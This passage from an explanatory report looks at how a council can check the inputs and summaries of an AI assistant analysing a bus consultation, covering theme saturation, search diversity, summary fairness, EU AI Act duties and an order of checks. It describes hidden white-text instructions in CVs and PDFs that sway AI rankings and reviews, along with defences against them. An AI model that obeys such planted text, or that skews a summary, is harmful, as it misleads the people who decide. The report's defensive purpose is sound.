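Suppose the officer reads 200 randomly chosen responses and lists every distinct reason, or theme. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* explains that small samples reveal only the most common themes. A theme that appears in 1 per cent of all responses has an 87 per cent chance of appearing in the 200, but one that appears in 0.1 per cent has only an 18 per cent chance.

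Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species, and many use a formula that Chao published in 1984:

estimated total = themes seen + f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₁ is the number of themes that appear in exactly one response and f₂ the number that appear in exactly two. If many themes turned up only once, there are probably others that chance kept out of the sample altogether.

Say the officer finds 30 themes, of which eight appear once (f₁) and four appear twice (f₂). The estimated total is 30 + 8²/(2 × 4) = 38, so at least eight themes are still unseen. *Knowing when to stop* (2025), which applies the formula to a catalogue of church chants, notes that this estimate is a minimum. The officer has therefore found at most 79 per cent of the themes (30 of 38). If no theme appears exactly twice, the formula divides by zero, and *CONSIGN* (2025) gives a corrected version that adds f₁(f₁ − 1)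 / (2(f₂ + 1)) to the observed count instead.

The result depends on what counts as a theme. *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the formula to music, calls the choice of what to treat as a species a crucial step. If a second officer merged four of the eight one-off themes into common ones, the list would have 26 themes, with four appearing once and four twice. The estimated total would then be 28, with two unseen themes instead of eight. An assistant that drew up the list could raise the estimate by misreading a response and adding a false one-off theme, or lower it by merging real one-off themes into common ones.

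The formula also doesn't account for people who could never have responded. Two towns could have identical online responses. In the first, riders without internet access might have the same reasons as everyone else. In the second, they might have twenty reasons of their own, such as being unable to book the taxi service that would replace the bus. The officer would count the same themes in both towns and estimate 38 each time.

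Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, found in simulations that the sample size needed to find every theme depends more on the average chance of observing a theme than on the number of themes. If a reason is held only by people who cannot respond, the chance of observing it is zero, however many online responses are collected. This problem is probably common. *Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods* reports that in 100 randomly selected studies with open-ended survey questions, 85 per cent of the researchers had used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach.

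The only way to fill this gap is to contact the missing people. If 20 riders without internet access gave five reasons that appeared in none of the 4,000 responses, the council would know that the consultation had missed something, whatever the formula's result.

### What a search finds and how it ranks it

*Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) was an early attempt to measure whether a search returns more than one side of an argument. Chen and Choi gathered 3,208 contentious questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, from debate material and American opinion surveys. Each question came with at least two perspectives, usually one for and one against. Search programs returned five passages of about 100 words each, and a small language model judged which perspectives each passage supported. A search succeeded only if the five passages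 together covered every perspective.

The table gives the best program's success rate for each collection. The last column shows how often every perspective appeared in a much larger pool made by combining the first 100 results from each of several other programs.

| Collection | All perspectives in the first five passages | All perspectives in the larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 18% | 63% |
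| Snapshot of the web | 40% | 89% |
| Pages found by Google | 35% | 81% |

On the web, most of the missing perspectives were available but ranked too low, whereas Wikipedia often did not contain them. The figures for the pool may be too high, because the imperfect judging model had hundreds of passages in which it might wrongly detect a perspective, but the gap between 40 and 89 per cent is still large.

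When the programs found only one side, it was usually the side that answered yes to the question. They also favoured whichever side the query stated. An officer who asks for evidence that cutting a bus route saves money will tend to find it, so they should run a second search for evidence that the cut does not save money.

A model can write such queries too. Chen and Choi had GPT-4 list possible perspectives on each question, then ran one search for each perspective. This improved coverage in six of eight combinations of program and collection, but usually not by much. One program's success rate on the web snapshot rose from 30.6 to 33.7 per cent. Another method, which penalised passages similar to those already chosen, helped in four combinations. Its benefit may have been limited because two passages can take the same side in quite different words.

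The programs are now at least two years old, and two opposing perspectives are a crude measure of diversity. Two people who oppose the cut, one because of hospital visits and the other because of school runs, would count as having the same perspective.

### What AI search engines cite

More recent studies look at the pages that AI search products cite, and the language of these pages differs greatly between products. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), 96 per cent of the sites cited by the Chinese assistant Qwen had Chinese titles, while about 76 per cent of those cited by ChatGPT had English ones. Some of the difference may reflect the languages in which people use each product, but someone who uses only one would rarely see the other's sources.

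Products also cite different pages for the same question. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot by dividing the number of pages two products both cited by the number that either cited. For the question with the most agreement, the average was 0.028. Two products that each cited ten pages and shared one would score 0.053, about twice as high. ChatGPT cited an average of 17.8 pages per answer, while Copilot cited 4.5.

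A few sites get a large share of each product's citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if every cited site gets the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few get nearly all of them. ChatGPT had the highest value, at 0.65, and Copilot the lowest, at 0.49. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found a similar pattern for news, and citations from OpenAI's models were again the most concentrated.

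Citation counts are only indirect evidence about viewpoints, because a single discussion site can contain dozens of opinions and ten newspapers may reprint the same press release. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) also warns that citations are an incomplete record of what a product read. Still, because the overlap is low, using a second search engine is an easy way to check for missing viewpoints. The officer can ask two products the same question, once for each side, save the cited pages and note any argument that appears in only one set.

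### Measuring fairness in a summary

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, proposed a way to measure whether a summary shortchanges a group. It has three steps:

1. Divide the source text by group, such as positive and negative reviews, and calculate each group's share of the words.
2. Estimate each group's share of the summary by comparing the summary's wording or meaning with what each group wrote.
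3. Call the summary unfair if any group's share of the summary is less than 80 per cent of its share of the source.

If opponents of the cut wrote 45 per cent of the consultation text, a summary that gave them less than 36 per cent would count as unfair by this measure. Because the measure counts words rather than people, a resident who writes six pages has more influence on it than one who writes a line.

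By this standard, 75 per cent of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon product reviews were unfair, as were 39 per cent of its summaries of Yelp business reviews. Human summaries had the same problem. On a sample from the same two sites, they were unfair more often than GPT-3.5's by two of the three versions of the measure and less often by the third. These rates are high partly because the test is strict. The Amazon reviews fell into five groups by star rating, and a few sentences can hardly represent all five fairly. GPT-4's average shortfall per group was only about 5.5 percentage points.

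Adding a definition of fairness to the instructions slightly lowered GPT-3.5's rate of unfair summaries, from 51.1 to 47.5 per cent, on tweets about an allergy drug grouped by the writer's sex. It hardly changed the rate on the Yelp reviews. These models are old, but the measure can be applied to any summary.

It does not protect very rare views, though. Suppose ten of the 4,000 responses point out that the nearest other stop has no kerb ramp. If those ten are of average length, they make up 0.25 per cent of the text, so a 400-word summary would have to give them only 0.8 of a word for their share to count as fair.

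### Tests on public opinions and consultations

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well summaries cover minority opinions. For each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 Americans gave an opinion and said whether they thought it differed from most people's. Eighteen models summarised the opinions. A smaller model, trained on people's ratings, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

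People who considered themselves a minority received lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that software identified as unusual in content also scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower. Randomly chosen opinions differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the gaps.

The people who felt out of step and the people who made unusual arguments were mostly different, with an overlap below 10 per cent. Many who felt out of step had written something quite ordinary. People with an unusual argument, such as that tariffs restart conversations about race, often did not realise it was rare, so a council that asked residents whether their view was unusual would miss many of the rare views.

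The study also gives a reason not to leave the check to another general-purpose model. When such models rated the summaries, their ratings correlated with people's at below 0.4, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The specially trained model reached about 0.48, which is still modest. The summaries stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to read, so giving an assistant all 4,000 responses at once may add little.

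The British government has tested its tool, Consult, on real consultations. Consult proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns themes to every response. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. It measures agreement with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect agreement. Consult's score against a single reviewer was 0.816, higher than the 0.710 between two reviewers.

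This does not prove that Consult is better than a person. Reviewers saw its themes before choosing their own and spent 19 seconds or less on half of the responses, so some may have accepted themes they would not have chosen themselves. For responses submitted through a campaign website, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against reviewers in one phase and 0.86 in the next, so the score apparently depends heavily on how people carry out the review.

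The results are even less informative about rare viewpoints. Reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of responses "none of the above", meaning they made a real point that fitted no listed theme. The Incubator for AI considers this low enough to show that the list was sufficiently complete. That is reasonable for common themes, but 4.5 per cent of the 70,738 responses in that phase is about 3,200, and several hundred of them could have shared one overlooked concern. The check on whether errors changed the ranking of themes also excluded any theme found in fewer than 5 per cent of responses. Consult's mistakes were usually omissions, since reviewers correcting its work added a theme almost three times as often as they removed one.

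The evaluation found no difference in accuracy between people with and without a disability, but it did not test any other trait. According to Computer Weekly, the developers of a similar tool for transport consultations warn that a model may do worse on responses written in poor English or slang.

For the council, these findings suggest four tests of the summary:

- **Read the leftovers.** At the same rate, about 180 of the 4,000 responses would fit no theme. An officer could read them in a day.
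- **Trace backwards.** The officer picks 50 responses at random and looks for each one's main point in the summary. *Traceable by Design* (2026) describes a system for EU consultations that links every extracted claim to its source paragraph. Such links expose invented claims, but only a search from response to summary exposes omissions.
- **Add the unusual ones.** A random 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including a view found in 5 per cent of responses, but only a 39 per cent chance for a view found in 1 per cent. The officer should therefore trace some responses that software picks out as unusual as well.
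- **Use a second model.** *When Models Disagree* (2026) analysed 1,260 comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock. Models that were similarly good at telling support from opposition still produced different themes. A theme that only one model reports is worth looking up in the responses.

### The model's own leanings

A model's training may also lead it to favour some views. Researchers first studied this by giving models questions from opinion surveys. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) reports that Santurkar and colleagues found that models expressed a single, left-leaning perspective and left out some demographic groups. Durmus and colleagues studied opinions from around the world in the same year. Those models have since been replaced, and answering a survey question is quite different from summarising a consultation.

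In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to the council's. American agencies publish proposed rules for public comment. The team gave several models 558 of these proposals, asked how each should change, and compared the answers with 43,371 claims from real comments. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' claims matched one that a person had made, and the kinds of argument also differed.

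| Share of claims | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Recommend a modification | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Argue about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Argue from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argue from personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed most often with government bodies or industry and least often with labour unions. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with government bodies 47 per cent of the time and with unions 26 per cent. GPT-5 had a smaller gap, agreeing with industry 68 per cent of the time and with unions 61 per cent. Other human commenters also agreed with unions less than with other groups, so part of the gap exists because unions took less popular positions.

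This is quite different from the left-leaning pattern of 2023. Both the models and the task have changed, and a model may lean differently when it criticises a technical rule than when it answers a survey question.

Models also tend to repeat each other. *Argument Collapse* (2026) found that in 195 debates from the New York Times, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments appeared only once within a debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models' arguments. This makes checking with a second model less reliable, because two models from different companies may overlook the same unusual argument.

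Both studies measure what models write when they have no file of responses to summarise. The results suggest which views an assistant might tone down or skip, especially flat opposition and personal stories, but not how often it does so when summarising responses that contain them. The council could test this by giving its assistant 100 responses, half firmly for the cut and half firmly against, and checking whether both sides sound equally firm in the summary.

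### Asking the model what is missing

The simplest way to find missing viewpoints is to ask the assistant what it has left out. A checklist from the University of Oxford's *AI bias busters* recommends asking "Who or what might be missing or underrepresented here?" and having the AI describe the case from a different angle. The checklist gives no evidence of how well this works.

In *Your Large Language Model is Secretly a Fairness Proponent* (2024), GPT-3.5 gave only certain perspectives in 83 of 100 cases and overlooked those of minority stakeholders. The researchers identified the missing perspectives by having the same model answer as a member of each group, so the model could produce them but did not do so without being asked.

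DOCKET provides a better test because it compares the results with what people really wrote. Each model wrote as seven kinds of commenter in turn, such as an industry representative or an advocacy group. With these roles, GPT-5 made 60.4 per cent of the claims found in the real comments, up from 37.8 per cent. But most of the gain came from writing more, since models given these roles usually produced three to six times as many claims. About 80 per cent of GPT-5's claims still matched nothing in the real comments, and it missed 40 per cent of what people had raised.

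A model's list of missing viewpoints is therefore best treated as leads to check. If the assistant suggests that shift workers may be missing, the officer can search the responses for them or ask some directly. The officer should not include the suggestion in the summary as though it came from a shift worker.

Asking the assistant what is missing also differs from writing in roles, so the council should test the question on its own files. The officer could remove every response that mentions the health centre, ask the question, then ask it again with the full set. If the assistant names health appointments only the first time, its answer probably reflects the gap in the files. If it names them both times, it is more likely repeating the groups that people usually mention in discussions of buses. If it names them neither time, the council should not treat its answers as evidence that nothing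 is missing.

### The objection of false balance

Some critics will object that searching for every viewpoint gives weak or fringe claims more attention than they deserve. If 3,900 residents describe how they use the bus and one claims that the taxi trade rigged the timetable, a summary that gives each view a paragraph would mislead councillors. An organised campaign could also manufacture a viewpoint to get it included.

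One reply is that finding a viewpoint does not require giving it equal space. Zhang and colleagues distinguish ratio fairness, where each group's share of the summary matches its share of the source, from equal fairness, where every group gets the same share. False balance results from applying equal fairness where ratio fairness belongs. The council can avoid it by putting a count beside each view, such as "raised in 12 of 4,000 responses".

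However, the number of people who give a reason is a poor guide to whether it matters. If only ten residents mention the missing kerb ramp, councillors still need to know about it, because it could leave a wheelchair user stranded and one visit to the stop would confirm it. It would make sense to report opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, and to include any checkable fact that could change the decision, however few people raise it. The alleged plot would then need evidence before councillors spent time on it. A resident who says she wants the bus to stay needs no such evidence, because she knows best what she wants.

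When residents send letters as part of a campaign, a summary should count the letters and the arguments separately. One American proceeding in DOCKET, on internet regulation, drew 25 million comments, many of them copies from mass campaigns. Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments and extracted the claims from one example of each. The council could do the same and report that 600 residents sent a standard letter making three points. This would include everyone who signed the letter without treating it as 600 separate arguments.

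A model can also create false balance even when no one is looking for more viewpoints. In DOCKET, models argued both sides of the same real point 18 per cent of the time. In *Argument Collapse*, 63 per cent of the models' essays took a strong position, compared with 76 per cent of the human ones. If nearly all the council's respondents opposed the cut, an assistant with the same tendency might still report that residents had mixed views. Putting the number of respondents beside each view would expose that error too.

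## What law and official guidance require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor data protection law requires an organisation to make all three checks before it acts on an AI system's answer. The AI Act comes closest, because from December 2027 it will make some users of systems it classes as high-risk responsible for the data they feed in. Most of the detailed advice on input data is voluntary.

The council in the bus example is British, so the Act would not normally bind it. Even an Irish council using the same assistant would probably have no duty under the Act regarding its input data. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the high-risk uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Summarising opinions about a bus route does not seem to be among them. A recruiter is a better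 example for this law, because software that screens job applications falls under employment.

### Duties of providers and deployers

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Three articles deal with data.

| Article | Who owes the duty | Which data | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Provider | Training, validation and testing data | Make the data relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors |
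| 15 | Provider | Training data and anything the system receives in use | Make the system resist attempts to manipulate it |
| 26(4) | Deployer | Input data that the deployer controls | Ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative |

According to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, the Act defines input data as data "provided to or directly acquired by an AI system" from which the system produces an output. For a recruiter, that means the CVs and the job description. The European Commission's *Article 26* limits the duty to data over which the deployer "exercises control". If the vendor's software also collects web pages about each applicant, the recruiter may not be responsible for those pages, though that is harder to argue if the recruiter could have switched the feature off.

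An organisation can be a deployer without running any software itself. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) describes Commission guidelines from November 2026 under which the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how people use it. A company that leaves its advertising agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer, but one that chooses the tool or sets its parameters probably is. The guidelines concern the Act's transparency rules, but their reasoning would presumably also apply to an employer and its recruitment agency.

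Article 26(4) requires less of the deployer than Article 10 requires of the provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, the provider must examine its data for bias, identify gaps and decide how to deal with them. It must also have suitable practices for preparing the data, including updating it. Article 26(4) has no such list and does not mention errors or dates. The better reading is that a file which no longer describes the applicant is not relevant, but the article does not state this, so a deployer could argue that an outdated file still meets the standard.

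The Commission's website puts a short summary above each article, and the summary can be stricter than the law. The summary of Article 10 says that data sets must be free of errors, whereas the article says "to the best extent possible". The summary also says that the requirements apply to all data sets, even if nobody trained a model, but in that case the article applies them only to the testing data. The Commission notes that its summaries are not legally binding, so an organisation should work from the article.

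The provider is mainly responsible for dealing with planted text. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. A CV with a hidden instruction fits that description, although the article does not mention prompt injection. The applicant may submit a CV but has no authority to change the ranking. Hidden data is a less certain case, because a model that uses a concealed list of skills has processed the file as the software delivered it and has not obviously made a mistake.

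This leaves a gap, because the provider owes the duty but the recruiter has the files. Other parts of Article 26 partly fill it. The deployer must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. A recruiter who found that white text regularly changed the rankings might well have to do this. Deployers must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. The article does not require the logs to include the text extracted from each file, which an investigator would need to find the white text later.

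### When the duties begin

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026 for most systems and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Systems | Articles 10, 15 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
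| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems | The date on which their design changes significantly, if that is later |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

On 20 November 2026, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still gave the first two dates. It warns companies not to expect another extension, because the Omnibus set fixed dates instead of waiting for technical standards. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus changed the deadlines but not the underlying obligations.

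According to the Omnibus's preamble, the exemption for older systems depends on when the first unit of a given type and model came onto the EU market. If a vendor sold its first copy of a screening tool in November 2027, a private employer could apparently buy the same tool in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26(4), provided the design had not changed significantly. Replacing the language model inside the tool might well count as a significant change, so products that vendors update often may not stay exempt for long.

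Deployers of every kind of AI system already have a duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI. It has applied since February 2025, and the Omnibus has now reduced it to taking measures that support the development of that knowledge. An Irish council would therefore have to help its officers understand the assistant, which could include teaching them about hidden text, but the law does not require the officers to reach any particular level of knowledge.

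### What "sufficiently representative" leaves open

The Act does not specify what data must be representative of. Article 10 refers to the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and to the place and setting. Article 26(4) refers only to the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider has in mind. A deployer can therefore tell which population to compare its data with if the vendor describes the product as a tool for ranking applicants to nursing jobs in Portugal, but not if the vendor describes it as a tool for analysing documents.

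The phrase also suits samples better than single cases. A consultation is a kind of sample, so it makes sense to ask whom it represents. A recruiter who uploads every application is not sampling, and if few women applied, the input accurately represents the applicants but not the people who could do the job. When the system assesses one person, the only workable meaning may be that the file should give a fair picture of that person.

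The Act also gives no threshold. If Article 26(4) did apply to the council's consultation, and nobody without internet access responded, the measures from earlier sections would lead to different conclusions about the older riders.

| Possible test | Riders over 65 | Riders without internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Representation ratio of at least 0.8 | Fails (0.4) | Fails (0) |
| At least 30 responses from the group | Passes (480) | Fails (0) |
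| Correct share after weighting | Passes | Fails, because there is nothing to weight |

The second column shows how much the result depends on the choice of test. The third shows that "sufficiently representative" has some meaning even without a test, since it would be hard to apply the phrase to data that left out a fifth of the people affected.

The Act's preamble explains the need for data quality only in general terms. *Recital 67*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that good data helps a system perform as intended and keeps it from becoming a source of unlawful discrimination. On that reading, a gap matters if it could make the system fail or treat a group unfairly. A deployer could then ignore harmless imbalances, but the recital gives no figure either.

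The Commission has not yet settled the matter. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 covered only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the duties would follow. The Omnibus now requires the Commission to cover Article 26 in its guidelines and to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities, among others.

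Technical standards are late too. The EU's standards bodies are writing standards that would turn the Act's general wording into procedures for providers. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) describes two drafts, as of June 2025, from the working group Davenport leads. One covers the life of a data set, from planning to retirement, and has passages on poisoned data. The other covers bias, and Davenport noted beside its section on measures of bias that help would be welcome. Thirteen months later, the Omnibus still cited late standards as a reason for the delay it introduced.

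### Personal data

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and covers personal data whether or not an organisation uses AI. Its accuracy principle requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Britain kept this principle in its own version of the law, so the council must follow it.

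The principle would apply if, for example, the council calculated weights from a list of free-pass holders that included people who had moved away. It would not apply to the ridership report, because passenger totals do not identify anyone. The law that is strictest about outdated data therefore does not cover the most damaging outdated file in the example. The principle also concerns the accuracy of each person's record, not the mix of people, so the council's 4,000 responses could all be accurate and still come from an unrepresentative group.

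Data protection law can make missing people harder to find, since it restricts the use of sensitive data such as health, ethnic origin and religion. Age and working hours are not on that list, but disability normally counts as health data. The Omnibus eases this by letting deployers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The permission covers ordinary AI systems as well as high-risk ones, so an Irish council might be able to use it. Several conditions apply:

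- Other data, including anonymous or artificial data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse, protects the data with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls and records who has access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

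The third condition could rule out some ways of dividing the work. For example, a bus company that held records of passengers' disabilities could not rely on this permission to pass them to the council for weighting. The regulation also states that the permission creates no duty to look for bias, so a deployer does not breach it by never asking who is missing.

### Models in American banks

American banking used to be a standard example of a sector where the users of a model had to check it, under 2011 guidance called SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

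The new guidance still covers inputs. It lists their quality among the factors that determine how risky a model is, and says that testing may include a critical assessment of "data quality, relevance, and inputs". Banks should then monitor whether changes in the market, their customers or the relevance of the data have affected the model. When they buy a model, they should try to understand the data behind it, although the vendor may keep some of it secret. The guidance also warns that several models can fail together if they rely on the same data.

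But it applies only to models that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce numerical estimates, and it expressly excludes generative AI and AI agents. It therefore covers a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, but not an AI assistant that summarises the borrower's letters for a loan officer, even though an applicant could hide instructions in a letter using white text. For such tools, the regulators refer banks to their own risk management. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, announced that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

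The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is also voluntary. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices.

### Voluntary guidance compared

In May 2025 the American agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, record where data came from, and verify files with digital signatures and checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. These checks protect data from tampering in storage or in transit, but they would not help the council much. The resident's white line was in the PDF from the start, so the checksum would match. The ridership report's checksum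 would also match, because the file has not changed since the health centre opened.

The same document recommends monitoring for data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually diverges from the data its developer used. Monitoring would help if passengers' habits appeared in new data, but not if the council kept uploading the old report.

The *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) from NIST, the American standards agency, suggests some 200 actions. They include deliberately attacking a system to see whether prompt injection works, and measuring how complete, representative and balanced the sources of training and testing data are. The profile sets no pass marks. In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and countering attacks that use AI.

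The guidance closest to the case of the council's PDF comes from OWASP, a non-profit group of security specialists, not an official body. The 2025 edition of its top ten risks for language model applications puts prompt injection first. OWASP describes a CV with white text that tells the model to recommend the candidate. It advises using extraction tools that detect hidden content and checking every document before it enters a collection. On outdated data, OWASP says only that a model may fail to replace what it learned in training with newer information from retrieval.

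ISO/IEC 5259, an international series of standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning, includes measures of how current, diverse and representative data is. It also sets out how an organisation should manage and document data quality. The organisation chooses the measures and targets that suit its purpose. The series was not written for detecting instructions hidden in a document.

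In the table, "test" means the text calls for a check with a result, "document" means it calls for a written record, and "attention" means it only mentions the subject. "Outcome" means the law requires a result but does not specify the method. A dash means the text does not address the fault directly.

| Law or guidance | Planted text | Outdated data | Missing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | – | Attention | Test |
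| AI Act, Article 15 | Outcome | – | – |
| AI Act, Article 26(4) | – | Outcome, if "relevant" covers age | Outcome |
| GDPR accuracy principle | – | Outcome, for personal data | – |
| US bank guidance | – | Test | Attention |
| *AI Data Security* | Test and document, for altered files | Test, for drift | Attention |
| NIST profile | Test | Attention | Test and document |
| OWASP list | Test | Attention | – |
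| ISO/IEC 5259 | – | Test and document | Test and document |

An organisation could cover most of the table by using the OWASP list for planted text and ISO/IEC 5259 for outdated data and missing perspectives. It still couldn't test whether a summary had dropped a rare argument, because the last column concerns people rather than viewpoints.

### Too vague or too heavy

Some lawyers and engineers think the Act's duties are too vague to follow. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15. The article requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and leaves it to the Commission to encourage ways of measuring that level. If the NCSC is right that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, "resilient" cannot mean immune, and a provider has to guess how many successful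 attacks are acceptable. Davenport's group left the Act's permission to use sensitive data out of its standards, partly because nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary".

Others object to the cost. The Omnibus says that the Act's burden has been heavier than expected, and that starting the high-risk rules on time could have raised costs significantly. It softened the rule on staff knowledge in response to complaints that strict requirements did not suit every organisation, especially small ones. American bank regulators have gone further and made their advice unenforceable.

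The two complaints are closely related. The Omnibus attributes the extra burden largely to missing standards and authorities, so companies' costs come partly from not knowing how much is enough. Taken literally, Article 26(4) imposes a modest duty, since it applies only to high-risk systems and only to data the deployer controls. But a cautious recruiter may pay for an elaborate audit while a careless one does nothing, and both could believe they had complied.

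A fixed number might not improve the data, although it would remove the uncertainty. The Census Bureau's vaccine survey could have passed a numerical test on education and race, yet its estimate was far too high. A recruiter or council that had to meet a required ratio would have a reason to measure the traits on which it scored well. In its guidelines on Article 26, the Commission could instead ask deployers to record which population they compared the data with, which groups they checked and which gaps remained. This would cost a small organisation little, and an inspector could see from the record if the organisation had never considered people without internet access.

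## Running the three checks together before a decision

No law prescribes an order for the three checks, but the order can affect the result. If the council's officer asked the assistant to find outdated claims while the white line was still in the files, the line might distort that answer too. An officer who compared the ages of the respondents with an old passenger count would get the wrong ratio. Five steps avoid both problems:

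1. Record every input and its provenance: where it came from, who could alter it and when it last changed. Keep the original files and the text the assistant received. Write down the decision, the claims it depends on and the people it affects.
2. Screen every file for hidden text and for instructions to an AI. Quarantine whatever the screens flag until a person has read it.
3. Find the date on which each critical claim was true, and confirm the claim at the live source.
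4. Compare the people in the data with the people affected, and look for missing viewpoints.
5. Run the assistant on the remaining material, check its summary, and decide whether to act on it.

Recording comes first because staff may later clean or remove a file, and an investigator would need the original.

Planted text has to be removed before a model helps with steps 3 and 4. Hidden instructions have swayed AI reviews of research papers, although *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) notes that some models resist them far better than others. A model asked which residents are missing from a consultation makes a similar judgement, so planted text could probably sway it too. Some of the screens in step 2 also use a model, so it makes sense to first run those that don't, such as rules about type size and colour.

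The check for outdated data comes before the check for missing perspectives because step 4 needs a current description of the population. Anything that staff collect in steps 3 and 4, such as ticket data or late responses, is a new input and also has to go through steps 1 and 2.

### Choosing an action

| Finding | Action | When staff can move on |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, or an instruction addressed to an AI | Quarantine the file | A person has read it, removed any planted text and kept what the author openly wrote |
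| A critical claim is outdated and a current source exists | Refresh the data | The new figure is in the context and the old one is out |
| An affected group or a likely viewpoint is missing, and there is time to ask | Seek the missing input | The group has answered, or the deadline has arrived |
| A remaining fault would not reverse the decision | Qualify the answer | The summary gives the date, gap or range beside the claim |
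| A remaining fault could reverse the decision | Refuse to act on the answer | Staff have repaired the fault or found another basis for the decision |
| Nobody can tell what the assistant read | Qualify the answer if little is at stake, otherwise refuse to act on it | Staff have repeated the task on a system that keeps its inputs |

The officer can check whether a fault could reverse the decision by trying the most extreme plausible values. Allowing for riders without internet access, the share of riders opposed to the cut was between 42 and 62 per cent. The majority could therefore be for or against the cut, so these riders' missing views could change the vote if councillors want to know what most riders think.

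Refusing to act also has consequences. If the bus contract were about to expire, postponing the vote might end the service anyway. In that case, councillors would have to use an answer with caveats, and could reasonably prefer whichever option is easier to undo.

The effort spent on checking should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, a blog post for internal auditors, recommends a quick check for low-stakes internal work and a careful review of anything that feeds a key decision. She assumes the inputs are sound, but the same rule works for checking inputs. For an internal briefing, an automatic screen and a glance at the dates may be enough. For a permanent cut to a bus route, the council should take all five steps and have a second officer review the result, since some passengers could lose a job or move house before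 the service came back. A three-month trial would be easier to reverse and need less checking beforehand.

The stakes can rise after a summary has been checked, for instance when a colleague copies an internal briefing into a paper for councillors. Anyone who reuses a summary should therefore find out which checks it has passed.

### The removal test

In the removal test, someone runs the task again without a suspect document to see whether the conclusion changes. Researchers call this leave-one-out attribution. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) describes a version for people who can see a model's probabilities. The effect of document d on an answer is

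effect(d) = log P(answer | all documents) − log P(answer | all documents except d).

A large positive value means the answer was much more likely with the document than without it. *CausalArmor* (2026) automates the same idea for security. It removes parts of the input to detect when outside text influences an assistant's action more than the user's request does, and activates its defence only then.

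An officer with a commercial assistant usually can't see the probabilities, but can compare conclusions:

1. Choose one conclusion to watch, such as whether the summary gives most space to residents who could manage without the route.
2. Run the task five times with all the documents, each time in a new session with the assistant's memory switched off.
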